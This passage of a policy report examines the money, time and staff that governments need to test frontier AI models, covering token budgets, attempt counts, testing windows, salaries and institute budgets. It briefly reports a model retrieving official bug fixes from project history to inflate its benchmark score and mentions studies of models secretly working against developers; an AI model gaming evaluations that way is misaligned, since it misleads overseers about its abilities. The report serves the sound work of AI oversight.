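where d gives the yearly change once performance is held constant. For the models that offered the best score for their price, costs fell by a factor of 5.3 a year on the science questions and 11.7 on the mathematics. The estimate for software was 4.7, but with only 13 data points its 90% confidence interval runs from 0.7 to 32, so the data are consistent with no fall at all. Software repair is also the closest of the three to the long tasks in which evaluators look for dangerous abilities.

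The cost of running the record-holding model on each benchmark rose by a factor of 3 to 18 a year. Gundlach and colleagues explain that if the price of computation falls tenfold but a slightly better score takes a hundred times as much computation, reaching the new record costs ten times as much. The range is rough because their data include only five to seven record-holders per benchmark.

More recent figures also show costs falling, with some interruptions. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) compares two OpenAI models that scored about 27% on a set of hard mathematics problems. The April 2025 model used 43 million output tokens and the December model used 5 million, which cut the cost to about a third in eight months. Epoch warns that small models trained to imitate larger ones do better on benchmarks than elsewhere, so costs may seem to be falling faster than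 they are.

*Claude Does More With Fewer Tokens* reports that running the Intelligence Index on Claude Opus 4.5, a frontier model, cost $1,498 in late 2025. By April 2026, running it on Claude Opus 4.7 at its highest setting cost about $4,800. Artificial Analysis sometimes revises the index, so part of the increase may come from harder tests. New models can also cost less to evaluate. In September, Astra matched Claude Fable 5.1's score at about 40% of the cost per task.

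A regulator that tests each new model at release faces these rising costs. If the $64,000 spent on model use in the example tripled each year, it would reach $576,000 after two years. If it grew eighteenfold each year, it would exceed $20 million over the same period. Few regulators could afford the higher rate for long, although they could reduce the cost by limiting the number of attempts.

The falling trend is of limited help to a regulator examining last year's models. It describes how quickly newer, cheaper models match an old score, but a regulator that has to establish what a particular model did last year cannot substitute one of them. The old model usually stays at the same price, and Gundlach and colleagues found only one case of a company changing what it charged for an existing proprietary model. That may be changing, since *EarthVerse* used a price of $30 per million tokens for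 OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in August 2026, and by September Artificial Analysis listed its output tokens at $20.

Falling prices help regulators more when they test smaller developers' models that have just reached last year's frontier. Testing those models at that level may cost a fifth or a tenth of what it cost to test the first model to reach it. The same trend makes early testing more urgent, because the models' abilities also become cheaper for anyone who wants to misuse them. Cottier (2025) makes this argument in *Rising Cost of Evaluations, Falling Cost of Intelligence* and estimates that thorough and timely evaluation would cost perhaps millions of dollars a year.

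### Who can afford it

A graduate student or a newsroom may be unable to afford even one GAIA run at the top price. A university group comparing six models on PaperBench, with three runs each, would need more than $150,000. Hugging Face's claim that money limits evaluation before technique does is convincing for outsiders like these.

This argument is less convincing for a national institute. Suppose the institute has a budget of $50 million a year. The full $408,000 evaluation would use less than 1% of that. If ten developers each released four models a year, testing all 40 at $128,000 each would cost about $5 million, or a tenth of the budget. If each attempt were allowed $300, the same 40 evaluations would cost nearly $99 million, about twice the budget. A well-funded institute could therefore afford ordinary tests of every major release, but not intensive tests of them all.

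Either version is a small expense for the developer compared with training the model. Hugging Face puts the cost of training a frontier model at $50 million to $100 million. The $408,000 evaluation is less than 1% of that, and the first intensive one, at about $2.7 million, is 3% to 5%. The developer also runs its own model at cost, while outsiders pay the list price.

List prices can overstate what outsiders pay. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) used subscriptions costing $800 a month and in the first four weeks got usage worth more than $15,000 at metered rates. *FutureSim* (2026), which tests how well agents forecast world events, also used subscriptions for the most expensive models and estimates that paying by the token might have cost ten times as much. Ordinary subscriptions only cover models sold to the public, so they don't help an institute that needs an unreleased model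 or one without its safety filter.

Evaluators of those models often depend on free credits from the developer. OpenAI gave METR free credits for the Hugging Face investigation, and METR (2026) reports that its standard policy is to accept such credits from the companies it assesses but refuse payment. These subsidies can be large. In March 2026, attackers found a key to METR's account for public models on a researcher's poorly secured server. Over three weeks, they used about $600,000 worth of free credits that the developer had given METR.

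METR (2026) gave several reasons for not noticing the extra usage sooner. Its staff were used to evaluations that consume huge numbers of tokens and produce odd error messages, and its internal dashboard did not show everyone when requests were hitting the developer's limits. Because METR was not paying, spending had no natural ceiling, and METR could not set one on that key. An organisation paying list price would probably have noticed an extra $200,000 a week.

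Free credits make independent evaluation look cheaper than it is, because the token bill doesn't appear in the evaluator's accounts. If a regulator hired the same evaluators to examine a company that refused to donate credits, it would have to pay for the tokens. In the example, free tokens would save the institute 16% of the ordinary budget and 87% of the intensive one, so the most demanding tests depend most on the developer's willingness to donate. The developer can also limit how fast testers use the model. Some testers told Axios that they share a single connection with others and hit its usage cap before they can finish a large evaluation.

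## Whether cheap or rushed tests miss dangerous capabilities

A capable model can score badly if the tester gives it too few attempts, stops each attempt too early, uses a poor scaffold, skips extra training that would have brought out the skill, or has no time to find out what went wrong. These shortcuts save money or time, but they tend to lower the score.

### How many failures are enough

If a model solves a task with probability r on each attempt, and the attempts are independent, the chance that it succeeds at least once in n attempts is 1 − (1 − r)ⁿ.

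| True success rate | Success seen in 3 attempts | In 10 attempts | In 100 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 6% | 18% | 87% |
| 10% | 27% | 65% | Over 99% |
| 30% | 66% | 97% | Over 99% |

If a model succeeds at a task in 2% of attempts, a tester who makes ten attempts will miss the ability about four times in five. When all ten attempts fail, the true success rate could still be as high as 26% at 95% confidence, because a model with that rate would fail all ten about 5% of the time. If a hundred out of a hundred attempts fail, the upper limit drops to 3%.

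Whether a 2% success rate is dangerous depends on whether the attacker can keep trying after a failure. An attacker who can try a hundred times unnoticed will probably succeed, but probably won't if the first failure sets off an alarm. Testers need to see 149 failures in a row to rule out a 2% rate. In the example budget for a safety institute, ten attempts at each of 200 tasks cost $16,000, and 149 attempts at each would cost about $238,000.

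"The Last Ones", a test run by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), simulates a 32-step attack on a company's network, from first scouting to full takeover. AISI estimates that the attack would take a human expert 20 hours. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that this Anthropic model, announced in April 2026, was the first to finish the simulation, in 3 of 10 attempts. If the model's true success rate is 30%, an institute that could afford only three attempts would have had a 34% chance of seeing them all fail and reporting that no model could complete the attack.

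The 30% is a rough estimate. Three successes in ten attempts are compatible with a true success rate anywhere from 7% to 65%, so the chance of three straight failures could be anywhere from 4% to 81%. Counting completed steps gives more information from the same attempts. Mythos Preview averaged 22 of the 32 steps and the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16, so even a short test would probably have shown that Mythos Preview got further.

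AISI later tested a newer version of Mythos Preview, which finished the simulation in 6 of 10 attempts. With so few attempts, the improvement could easily be luck. But AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that the newer version also finished a second simulation, which no model had completed before, in 3 of 10 attempts.

### Attempts that end too early

Extra attempts don't help if each one stops too soon. No model that AISI tested could complete The Last Ones with fewer than 30 million tokens. A tester who capped each attempt at 10 million tokens would probably have recorded only failures, however many attempts they ran.

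In its July 2026 research briefing *More compute, more capability*, AISI argued that a model's ability rises with the compute it can use, so a score from a single compute budget is a lower bound if ability is still rising at that budget. AISI warned that developers and governments may underestimate models as a result, and that "the most informative evaluations may be expensive," as reported in MLex's *AI cyber risks may be understated by lower-budget tests, UK institute warns* (2026).

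Most of the evidence comes from *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026), which covers seven benchmarks and 12 models that OpenAI and Anthropic released between April 2025 and April 2026, from OpenAI's o3 to Mythos Preview. Ten of the models attempted 71 cybersecurity tasks that required exploiting a weakness to retrieve a hidden piece of text. Each model had five attempts per task, with up to 50 million tokens per attempt, and all ten were still improving at that limit. About 8% of the tasks were solved only in attempts that used more than 10 million tokens.

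The token cap also changes the apparent length of the tasks a model can handle. AISI measures this length as the time a human expert would need for tasks the model completes 80% of the time. For the best models, raising the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens increased the estimate from about 2 hours to 14. The estimate for one slightly weaker model rose from 40 minutes to 4 hours. The 14-hour figure is uncertain because, in May, the longest task in AISI's suite took 12 hours and only six took eight hours or more. The weaker model's estimates are well within the suite's range, and they rose by about the same proportion.

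A low cap affects long tasks most because they need more tokens. AISI found that the number of tokens needed rises roughly in line with the time a human would take, from thousands for a one-minute task to millions for an hour's work and billions for a week's. A cheap test therefore cuts off the hardest tasks first, which are the ones a rule about dangerous abilities is most likely to concern.

This problem is fairly new. In March 2026, AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, a joint study with the security company Irregular, noted that extra tokens had rarely changed results for older models, which lost track of their work or couldn't recover from mistakes. Models released since November 2025 could make use of 10 to 50 times the usual token budget. In AISI's example, a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens might reach 30% with 50 million. AISI also found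 that each doubling of the budget adds about the same number of percentage points, which is five to six in this example. Gaining the next five or six points would mean doubling the budget again, from 50 million to 100 million tokens per attempt.

These longer attempts are still affordable. At the 50-million cap, AISI's attempts cost about $10 on average, because many finish early, and none cost more than $60. At that average, five attempts at each of the 71 tasks would cost about $3,550, and a hundred attempts at each would cost about $71,000. Costs become substantial for tasks that take a person a week or more. An attempt that uses a billion tokens would cost at least $1,000 with GPT-6 Astra, even if every token were text the model had already processed, and a hundred attempts at one such task would cost at least $100,000.

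Astra's results on *FrontierMath Erdős*, the test on unsolved mathematics problems, show the same effect outside cybersecurity. Astra solved five problems, but three of them only in extra attempts that Epoch AI ran with larger budgets. The successful attempts on those three cost from $363 to $1,384 each, so the standard limit of $300 would have stopped them all before they finished.

Epoch ran Astra two to five times on most of the other problems, without success. That is thin evidence about any single problem, since two failures are compatible with a true success rate of up to 78%, and five with a rate of up to 45%. Taken together, the 172 failures put Astra's average success rate on these problems below about 2%. Epoch now lists 17 of the 68 problems as solved by anyone, many of them in OpenAI's October release of proofs from an unreleased model. Those proofs are weak evidence of what Astra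 could have done with a larger budget, because they came from a different model whose budget is undisclosed, but they show that AI could solve several of the problems soon after a standard test had recorded failures.

### Scaffolds, training and expert time

A model can also fail a test because of its scaffold, the software around it. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025) found that a scaffold built for the task beat a general-purpose one in 9 of 12 comparisons on reproducing research papers and in 11 of 12 on fixing software bugs. The general-purpose scaffold was usually cheaper to run, so a tester who chose it to save money would have underestimated the models' abilities. The better scaffold can also depend on the model. On a set of web-browsing tasks, Anthropic's models did better with one scaffold and OpenAI's with another.

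Someone has to read the records to find such problems. On three benchmarks, Kapoor and colleagues found that the model hit an obstacle, such as a crashing browser or a missing file, in roughly 40% of failed tasks. One benchmark's instructions told models not to guess, and Claude Opus 4.1 declined to answer some questions even after finding the information it needed. A tester who looked only at the scores would have concluded that the models couldn't do these tasks or answer these questions.

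Fine-tuning, a short round of further training on examples of a task, can bring out skills that a model doesn't show by default. Anyone who steals or downloads a model's weights can fine-tune it, but an outside tester of a closed model needs the developer's permission. McFadyen and colleagues gave the models larger budgets, summaries of their own earlier work and repeated chances to submit an answer, but did not fine-tune them. They describe their results as a lower bound on what the models can do.

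### Days instead of weeks

Testers who have the money for long attempts may not have the time. Some told Axios in July 2026 that they now get days with a model before release where they used to get weeks. The blogger miclchen, in *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, has collected examples from system cards, the reports that developers publish with new models:

- Claude Sonnet 4.5, September 2025: AISI received an early version seven days before launch. Anthropic called this "fairly short notice".
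- Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025: AISI tested for eight days. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation had a week, including two or three days of attempts to break the safeguards.
- Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026: AISI had three working days.

METR did most of the work for one of its assessments in a single week, according to the same list. These dates don't prove that anyone missed a dangerous ability, and institutes can keep testing a model after its release. But if a rule makes release depend on a test result, the decision can only be based on what testers are able to find beforehand.

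Usage limits further reduce how much testing an institute can do in a short window. Suppose it wants ten attempts at each of 200 tasks, with up to 50 million tokens per attempt, and the developer limits it to 2 million tokens a minute. If every attempt used its full budget, the test would take 35 days. In three days, the institute could complete about 170 full attempts, or less than one per task. With a cap of 2.5 million tokens per attempt, the whole test would take about 42 hours. Even if the tokens are free, the usage limit thus encourages the institute to set a low token cap, which can understate the model's capabilities.

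Some attempts take a long time even on a fast connection, because each step depends on the one before. Astra's two solutions in the standard Erdős test took 15 and 16 hours. A tester with three days could run many such attempts in parallel, but would have no time to study the failures, fix the scaffold and try again. METR also gets spurious rate-limit errors in large evaluations of unreleased models, which add work because testers have to tell connection faults from model failures.

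Longer testing periods are possible. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR four weeks and access to their most capable internal models, including the models' raw reasoning. The report assessed the risks of AI agents the companies use internally, so no product launch depended on its result.

### When more effort buys nothing

Spending more on a test often fails to raise the score. Hugging Face cites the Holistic Agent Leaderboard as evidence that higher reasoning effort, a setting that makes a model think for longer before it acts, lowers accuracy in most runs. The detailed results support a slightly weaker claim, that accuracy was equal or lower in 21 of 36 comparisons. For Anthropic's models, "high" effort meant only 4,096 tokens of reasoning, and all the models tested date from 2025. The comparisons also concern how much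 a model thinks at each step, so they provide little evidence about the effect of letting it work for longer.

Sun, Kwon and colleagues (2026), in *What Effort Level Should I Choose?*, repeated the exercise with newer models. On 89 command-line tasks, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol solved 76 at high effort and 73 at the next setting up, where it failed eight tasks it had solved at high effort and solved five it had failed. Each task ran only once per setting, and when the researchers ran another benchmark four times, such reversals occurred about as often as chance would predict. The extra effort brought no benefit for someone choosing a product, but a tester looking for dangerous abilities would count all 81 tasks that the model solved at either setting.

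Higher effort can also inflate a score. On a set of software bugs, the same model looked up the official fix in the project's history on 16% of tasks at low effort and 75% at very high effort. When Sun and colleagues removed the history and restricted internet access, the model's success rate at very high effort fell from 77% to 59%.

The total token budget at which returns level off depends on the kind of task. McFadyen and colleagues compared the budgets that testers commonly use with much larger ones and averaged the gains over six models.

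| Benchmark | Usual budget per attempt (tokens) | Larger budget | Average gain (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam, expert questions | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| FrontierMath, hard mathematics | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| TerminalBench, command-line tasks | Up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro, software bugs | Up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
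| HealthBench, medical advice | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

The first two gains varied widely between models, and the mathematics figure rests on only 12 problems. The usual budget for the software tests is already large enough. Raising the budget from 1 million to 10 million tokens improved scores by about 25%, according to AISI, but further increases added little. On medical advice, where a model can't easily check its own answers, every model's scores levelled off within the usual 16,000 tokens. AISI thinks extra compute helps most where a model can test its work, for example by running code or trying an exploit.

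The scoring method accounts for some of the gains. A model could submit up to 999 answers per attempt, and the attempt succeeded if any of them was correct. In half of the attempts, the model was also told whether each answer was right. On Humanity's Last Exam, repeated submissions added 25 points with this feedback and 9 without it. Giving feedback is fair in a hacking test, since an attacker can see whether a break-in has worked. Someone following a model's instructions for making a toxin may not learn whether they are working until late in the process, so a score obtained with feedback could overstate that danger.

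The objection therefore holds for many ordinary benchmarks, but it is weakest for cybersecurity, where McFadyen and colleagues found that none of the ten models levelled off on the shorter tasks.

### What a rule would have to fix

Suppose a law bans releasing a model without a filter if it breaks into more than 20% of a set of practice networks. Without a filter, AISI's example model would comply if tested at 2 million tokens per attempt, where it scores 5%, but not at 50 million, where it scores 30%. If the law doesn't set the token limit, the tester's choice of limit determines whether the model complies.

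Paying for fewer attempts can also cost a regulator more in the end. Suppose a test costs $100,000 to prepare and $1,600 for one attempt at each of 200 tasks, and a model can solve only one of those tasks, in 2% of attempts. As in the worked example of the inspection game, breaking the rule saves the developer $10 million, the penalty is $100 million, and catching a violation is worth $20 million to the regulator.

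| Attempts per task | Cost of a test | Detection rate | Share of releases tested | Violation rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $101,600 | 2% | No rate deters | 100% |
| 10 | $116,000 | 18% | 55% | 3.2% |
| 100 | $260,000 | 87% | 12% | 1.5% |

With a single attempt per test, the average penalty is only $2 million, so the developer breaks the rule even if it is certain to be tested. A test with a hundred attempts costs more than twice as much as one with ten, but the regulator needs so many fewer tests that its average spending per release falls from about $63,000 to $30,000. The violation rate also halves. This advantage comes from spreading the cost of preparation over more attempts, so it would shrink if the test were cheap to prepare.

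The European Union has chosen a general standard of effort. Under the *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), a voluntary code for providers of the most capable models, companies accept that they will often have to use at least the "state of the art" in assessing and reducing risks, unless a less advanced method can conclusively rule the risk out. This standard adapts as testing improves, but developers can dispute what it requires. For example, a developer could defend a much weaker safety test by citing AISI's cap of 2.5 million tokens per attempt. AISI used that cap in July 2026, the same month it warned about low budgets, for a comparison that gave each model five attempts at 70 tasks. It keeps the cap for some purposes because it makes results comparable over time, and because the best models otherwise succeed so often that AISI can't estimate how long a task they can handle.

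The code is similarly vague about access for external evaluators. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) point out that it calls for "appropriate" access without defining the word, and that evaluators often get too little time and information to be rigorous.

A fixed token budget would be easier to enforce but would go out of date quickly. AISI is trying to define "minimum informative budgets" by checking whether a model stops solving new tasks as its budget grows. A law could similarly require testers to keep raising the budget until doubling it again adds almost nothing. That point comes early for software bugs, but none of the ten models had reached it at 50 million tokens on AISI's cybersecurity tasks, so the rule would also need a maximum budget.

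The budget of a plausible attacker would be a sensible ceiling on test spending. McFadyen and colleagues note that results at high budgets indicate what well-funded groups could do, while results at low budgets matter for misuse by people with little money. A rule aimed at ordinary criminals might cap spending at $1,000 per target, and one aimed at hostile governments would need a much higher cap. The ceiling would need regular review, because the same $1,000 buys more capability each year.

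Regulators don't need to spend the maximum on every model. One success in a cheap test shows that a model can do the task, so testers can start with a small budget and raise it only for the tasks the model fails. Sun and colleagues tried this with effort settings and solved at least as many tasks as with the highest setting throughout. Models that keep failing need the full budget, since only a thorough test can support a claim that they are safe. For those models, the law would also have to guarantee testers enough days and a fast enough connection to use the required budget.

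## Whether governments can hire enough evaluators

Bigger token budgets and longer testing periods help only if an institute has the staff to use them. In the example budget for a safety institute, specialists spend 3,200 hours building tasks, setting a human baseline and reading records. That work would take a full-time team of six more than three months.

Evaluating AI systems takes several kinds of skill. METR has advertised for machine-learning engineers who can design tasks that test whether a model is dangerous, check them against human results, run them, and try different ways of eliciting the model's abilities. Someone on the team must know enough statistics to tell a real improvement from a lucky run. The team also needs experts in the danger it is testing for, such as a hacker for cybersecurity or a biologist who knows which laboratory steps are hard.

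Investigating an accident takes yet another set of skills. For a cyberforensics job in August 2026, METR hoped to find people with experience in analysing software exploits, examining the internals of models, and conducting formal investigations for the police, an intelligence service or an accident board. Few people are likely to have done all three, because serious incidents involving AI agents are recent.

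Governments also have to vet the people they hire. The AI Security Institute's *Expression of Interest*, an advertisement for technical staff, requires a criminal record check and basic security clearance, and states a strong preference for people who could pass a counter-terrorism check. Some posts need higher clearance.

Engineers learn to run the most capable models mainly at the companies that build them, so a regulator often has to recruit from the companies it will examine. Paul Christiano, the head of AI safety at CAISI, the US institute, used to lead alignment work at OpenAI. This background can also be a political problem. In April 2026, the White House removed Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, four days after he started as CAISI's director. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* attributes this partly to the administration's dislike of Anthropic.

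### What the jobs pay

US federal salaries are usually capped at the top of the GS-15 grade, which was $195,200 in Washington, DC, in 2025, according to the Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank based there. In the summer of 2026, METR offered far more for a *Member of Technical Staff, Evaluation Execution*, who runs evaluations. The table converts British salaries at $1.35 to the pound.

| Employer | Post | Annual salary |
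|---|---|---|
| AISI | Most technical offers, 2026 | £65,000 to £145,000 ($88,000 to $196,000) |
| US government | Top of the ordinary scale, Washington, 2025 | $195,200 |
| METR | Running evaluations, summer 2026 | $286,000 to $503,000 |
| METR | Cyberforensics, August 2026 | $402,000 to $579,000 |
| OpenAI | Head of preparedness, December 2025 | $555,000 plus shares |

METR's lowest salary for running evaluations is almost 50% higher than the most AISI usually pays. The European Commission's AI Office, which enforces the EU AI Act's rules on general-purpose models, also pays less than METR. It has recruited technology specialists as contract staff, whose pay started at roughly €4,000 a month before allowances in 2024. EU staff pay an EU tax instead of national income tax, which narrows the gap somewhat.

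METR's salaries have risen. It offered research engineers $180,000 to $420,000 in 2024, and in March 2026 it advertised $250,000 to $450,000 for a *Member of Technical Staff, Research*, with more for exceptional people. The two posts differ, so these figures are only a rough guide to how fast pay in this market is rising.

METR says its base salaries are competitive with those at the top AI companies. But the companies also give employees shares, which governments and nonprofits cannot match. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) mentions Anthropic's recent stock market flotation, which will have made some of those shares much easier to sell.

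Even METR's salaries have not attracted enough people. Its chief executive, Beth Barnes, told Business Insider in the summer of 2026 that it was short of talent rather than money. METR had about 35 employees at the time, according to Business Standard's *What is METR, the US-based nonprofit evaluating frontier AI systems?* Haggstrom's *The situation we are in* quotes a statement in which METR calls itself "woefully under-resourced" and describes struggling to run all the evaluations that companies and governments request.

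Barnes is describing one employer, which may be unusually selective, and talking about its vacancies in an interview could also help it recruit. But METR's experience suggests that a government could double its salaries and still have trouble hiring.

### What the institutes can spend

A government first needs money to create the posts. Congress gave CAISI $10 million for fiscal 2026. A $10 million loan from a federal technology fund, spread over two years, brought its budget to about $15 million. IFP's cost model roughly estimates how many people different budgets could support. It uses a full cost of $350,000 per employee, adds 10% for other overheads, and then adds 10% of the new total for outside contracts and 8% for compute.

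| Annual budget for CAISI | Where the figure comes from | Staff it could support |
|---|---|---|
| $10 million | Congress, fiscal 2026 | 22 |
| $15 million | The same, plus half the loan | 33 |
| $20 million | A bill before the House, H.R. 9363 | 44 |
| $27 million | White House request for fiscal 2027 | 59 |
| $84 million | IFP's estimate for a fully equipped CAISI | 185 |
| $100 million | Representative Jay Obernolte's suggestion | 220 |

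Obernolte wrote H.R. 9363, which would give CAISI a basis in law. When a House committee considered the bill in June, he proposed an amendment to raise CAISI's budget to $100 million, then withdrew it, saying nobody could yet know exactly how much CAISI would need (FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*). Transformer also attributes the withdrawal to House rules, which barred the committee from going above $20 million.

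Congress has not settled the budget for fiscal 2027, which began in October. By 30 November it had passed none of the 12 annual spending bills, according to IBTimes UK's *Congress Faces Dec 11 Shutdown Deadline*, and a stopgap law keeps most spending at 2026 levels until 11 December. The White House budget office is preparing for another stopgap that would last until 31 March, according to the law firm Akin's *Stuffed Agenda, Unfinished Approps* (2026). The Senate's draft bill includes $1.1 billion for CAISI's parent agency, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), but the Senate Appropriations Committee Republicans' *Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies, 2027* summary gives no figure for CAISI.

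CAISI could therefore have less to spend this year than last. The loan covered only fiscal 2025 and 2026, so unless something replaces it, stopgap funding at last year's level would leave CAISI with about $10 million.

The administration could give CAISI more money without waiting for Congress. In a letter to the House spending committee, the campaign group Americans for Responsible Innovation and its allies put NIST's 2026 budget at $1.85 billion, including $55 million for AI research and measurement (ARI (2026)). IFP estimates that NIST's leaders can choose how to spend roughly 70% of the $1.1 billion account that funds its laboratories. Using that account to raise CAISI's budget to $84 million would take about a tenth of the flexible money, leaving less for other research.

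Transformer reports that Britain's AISI has almost six times the funding of its American counterpart, CAISI, and more than three times the staff. That implies a budget of just under $90 million and nearly twice as much money per employee, even though British salaries are no higher. AISI presumably spends the difference on compute, grants and outside specialists. IFP calculates that the United States would have to spend $850 million a year to devote the same share of its government budget to testing AI as Britain does.

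The EU AI Office had more than 125 staff in 2025, but many of them were lawyers, economists and policy officials. That mix is reasonable for a regulator that has to write guidance and defend fines in court, but the office could test fewer models than one would expect from its headcount.

### Ways round the pay gap

AISI pays its technical staff an allowance on top of the normal civil service salary. At the highest level, the allowance adds £70,395 to a base salary of £74,605. The pension contribution is 28.97% of the base salary alone, so the allowance doesn't increase it.

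The allowance probably helps AISI compete with other employers in London, but it can't explain why AISI is so much larger than CAISI. AISI's top salary is almost the same as the US ceiling, and CAISI can exceed that ceiling under special authorities for senior scientists and for posts outside the normal hiring rules. The difference in size depends more on how many posts each government pays for. AISI also offers access to unreleased models and "ample compute", which may matter to researchers who would otherwise have to join a developer to get them.

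Secondments let a government borrow people who would not accept a permanent post. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told Congress in July that testing experts could easily earn more in the private sector and that he wanted them to come for "tours of duty". US agencies can already borrow staff from one another, and from universities and some nonprofits. The Institute for Progress considers these arrangements too piecemeal to staff even a minimal version of the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. An expert who comes from a developer and expects to return there also has a conflict of interest. When short-term employees leave, an institute loses much of what they learned about its tests.

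Governments can pay contractors market rates without changing their own pay scales. In 2025 the European Commission offered contracts worth about €9 million for technical help in assessing risks from AI models, including cyberattacks and biological weapons. But contractors must recruit from the same small group of specialists, and the Commission still needs enough experts of its own to judge the quality of their work.

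The Commission can also consult a scientific panel of 60 independent experts, which it set up on 1 June 2026. An alert from the panel triggers the Commission's investigative powers, and a group of 20 members can ask the Commission to demand documents from a developer. TNW reports that at least 80% of the members must come from the EU, the European Economic Area or the European Free Trade Association, and no more than three can come from any one country. The panel can therefore have at most three Americans and three Britons, although most of the leading developers and independent evaluators are in the United States and Britain.

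The experts advise the Commission alongside their other jobs. If each gave two days a month, the panel would do about as much work as six full-time employees. It could help the Commission decide which models to investigate and whether a test was sound, but it couldn't do much of the testing.

### What happened when drug companies paid for reviewers

Governments could charge AI developers fees to pay for more evaluators, as the United States does with drug companies to pay for drug reviewers. Under a 1992 law, companies pay the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) when they apply for approval of a medicine. The FDA used the fees to hire hundreds more reviewers, and in return agreed to deadlines for its decisions.

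The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found in 2002 that the median approval time for standard new drugs had fallen from about 27 months in 1993 to about 14 months in 2001. But it found that the FDA was losing scientists at a higher rate than comparable agencies. The fees had paid for more posts but had not removed the limits on federal pay. In 2016, Congress passed another law allowing the FDA to pay some scientists above the usual scale.

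The deadlines may have made some drug approvals less safe. The political scientist Daniel Carpenter and his colleagues reported in 2008 that drugs approved just before a deadline were more likely to have safety problems later, although FDA staff disputed the data. An AI regulator that promised companies quick decisions in exchange for fees could face similar pressure to stop testing early.

Fees on this scale would be affordable for AI developers. If ten developers each released four models a year, a fee of $2.1 million per release would cover the $84 million budget that IFP proposes for CAISI. A drug company pays more than $4 million to submit a new drug with clinical data. But drug companies accepted the fees partly because they can't sell a medicine until the FDA approves it, so faster reviews earned them money. An American AI developer can release a model without CAISI's approval, so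 it has no such reason to support a fee.

### The cost of one team for one month

One way to check whether people are scarcer than compute is to compare what a government would spend on each in a month of testing. A team of six is realistic. The blogger thezvi reports in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that the evaluation organisation Apollo Research is placing six people inside OpenAI for four months to look for signs that models might secretly work against their developer.

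A team of six paid at the top of the ordinary US scale costs about $176,000 a month, including overheads. With the same allowance for overheads, the team would cost about $134,000 at the middle of AISI's pay range and about $355,000 at the middle of METR's range for running evaluations. The table uses the US figure and assumes the team completes one evaluation in that month using existing tasks. Reading the records takes 400 hours, leaving a little over half the team's time to improve scaffolds, study failures and write the report.

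| Work done in the month | Staff | Compute | Compute as share of total |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI's 71 cybersecurity tasks, five attempts each | $176,000 | $3,550 | 2% |
| The example evaluation, 8,000 attempts at $8 | $176,000 | $88,000 | 33% |
| The same, at $300 per attempt | $176,000 | $2.4 million | 93% |

The second and third rows include the cost of machines for the practice networks and of grading by another model. Staff cost more than compute in ordinary testing, but much less than compute in the most intensive testing. Compute can also cost more than staff in an investigation. METR's Hugging Face inquiry used about $400,000 in credits in six days, while six people at METR's rates would have cost about $100,000 for the same period.

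IFP's budget for an $84 million CAISI is based on ordinary testing. It allows about $5.7 million a year for compute, which would pay for only two evaluations at $300 per attempt.

By these figures, the earlier example also undercounted the cost of people. It assumed $100 an hour for specialists, but a GS-15 employee costs about $195 an hour, including overheads, over a working year of 1,800 hours. METR used $150 when it compared the costs of human and AI research, according to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric*. At $195, the 3,200 hours of work would cost $624,000, raising the evaluation's total from $408,000 to about $712,000.

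An institute with enough money can buy more compute within days, provided the developer raises its usage limits. Hiring an experienced evaluator can take months, and may fail even at the highest salary the government is allowed to offer. Evaluators are therefore harder to get than compute, even for tests where compute costs more. AI can't yet make up for the shortage. Newsroom America reported in November that AI models had designed evaluations for METR's staff, who found none of them useful.

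### How many people would be enough

The number of evaluators a government needs depends mainly on how closely it wants to watch developers. Spending one team-month on each of 40 releases a year would take 20 full-time evaluators. Having separate teams for cyberattacks, biological weapons and loss of control over AI agents would raise that to 60. CAISI could pay about that many with the $27 million the White House has requested, if it could recruit them and had no other work. It would also need spare capacity, because releases come in clusters and developers may allow only a few days for testing.

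Auditing the companies themselves takes more people. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* describes evaluators with company laptops, office space and access to internal tools. Placing six people permanently at each of ten developers would take 60 more, for a total of 120. That would cost about $55 million a year on IFP's assumptions. A rich country could afford this, but it would need more than three times as many people as METR employed in the summer, and METR could not fill its own vacancies.

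Such audits also occupy people for a long time. According to Rodriguez in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, METR recently spent 11 weeks examining whether AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. The six researchers METR has now placed at Anthropic equal about a sixth of METR's summer workforce, and OpenAI has also chosen METR as one of its four outside assessors. METR raised about $71 million in commitments in the six months to August, so it has money to grow. But if it hires evaluators from AISI or CAISI, the total number of people able to check AI companies stays the same. Governments would increase that number by training people who have never worked at a frontier developer, but this takes longer than outbidding one another for people who have.

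## How far shared tools and automation can cut the cost

If governments can't hire many more evaluators soon, they can try to get more done with the ones they have. Institutes can shorten their tests, have AI models do part of the auditing, or share software and results to avoid doing the same work twice.

### Free software for running tests

AISI's *Inspect* is a free framework for writing and running evaluations. An evaluator sets up each test as a "task" made up of a dataset, a solver and a scorer. The dataset lists the problems, each with a correct answer or guidance for grading. The solver is the procedure for getting an answer, which can be a single question to the model or a full scaffold. The scorer marks the answer, either by comparing text or by having another model grade it. Inspect saves a log of each run.

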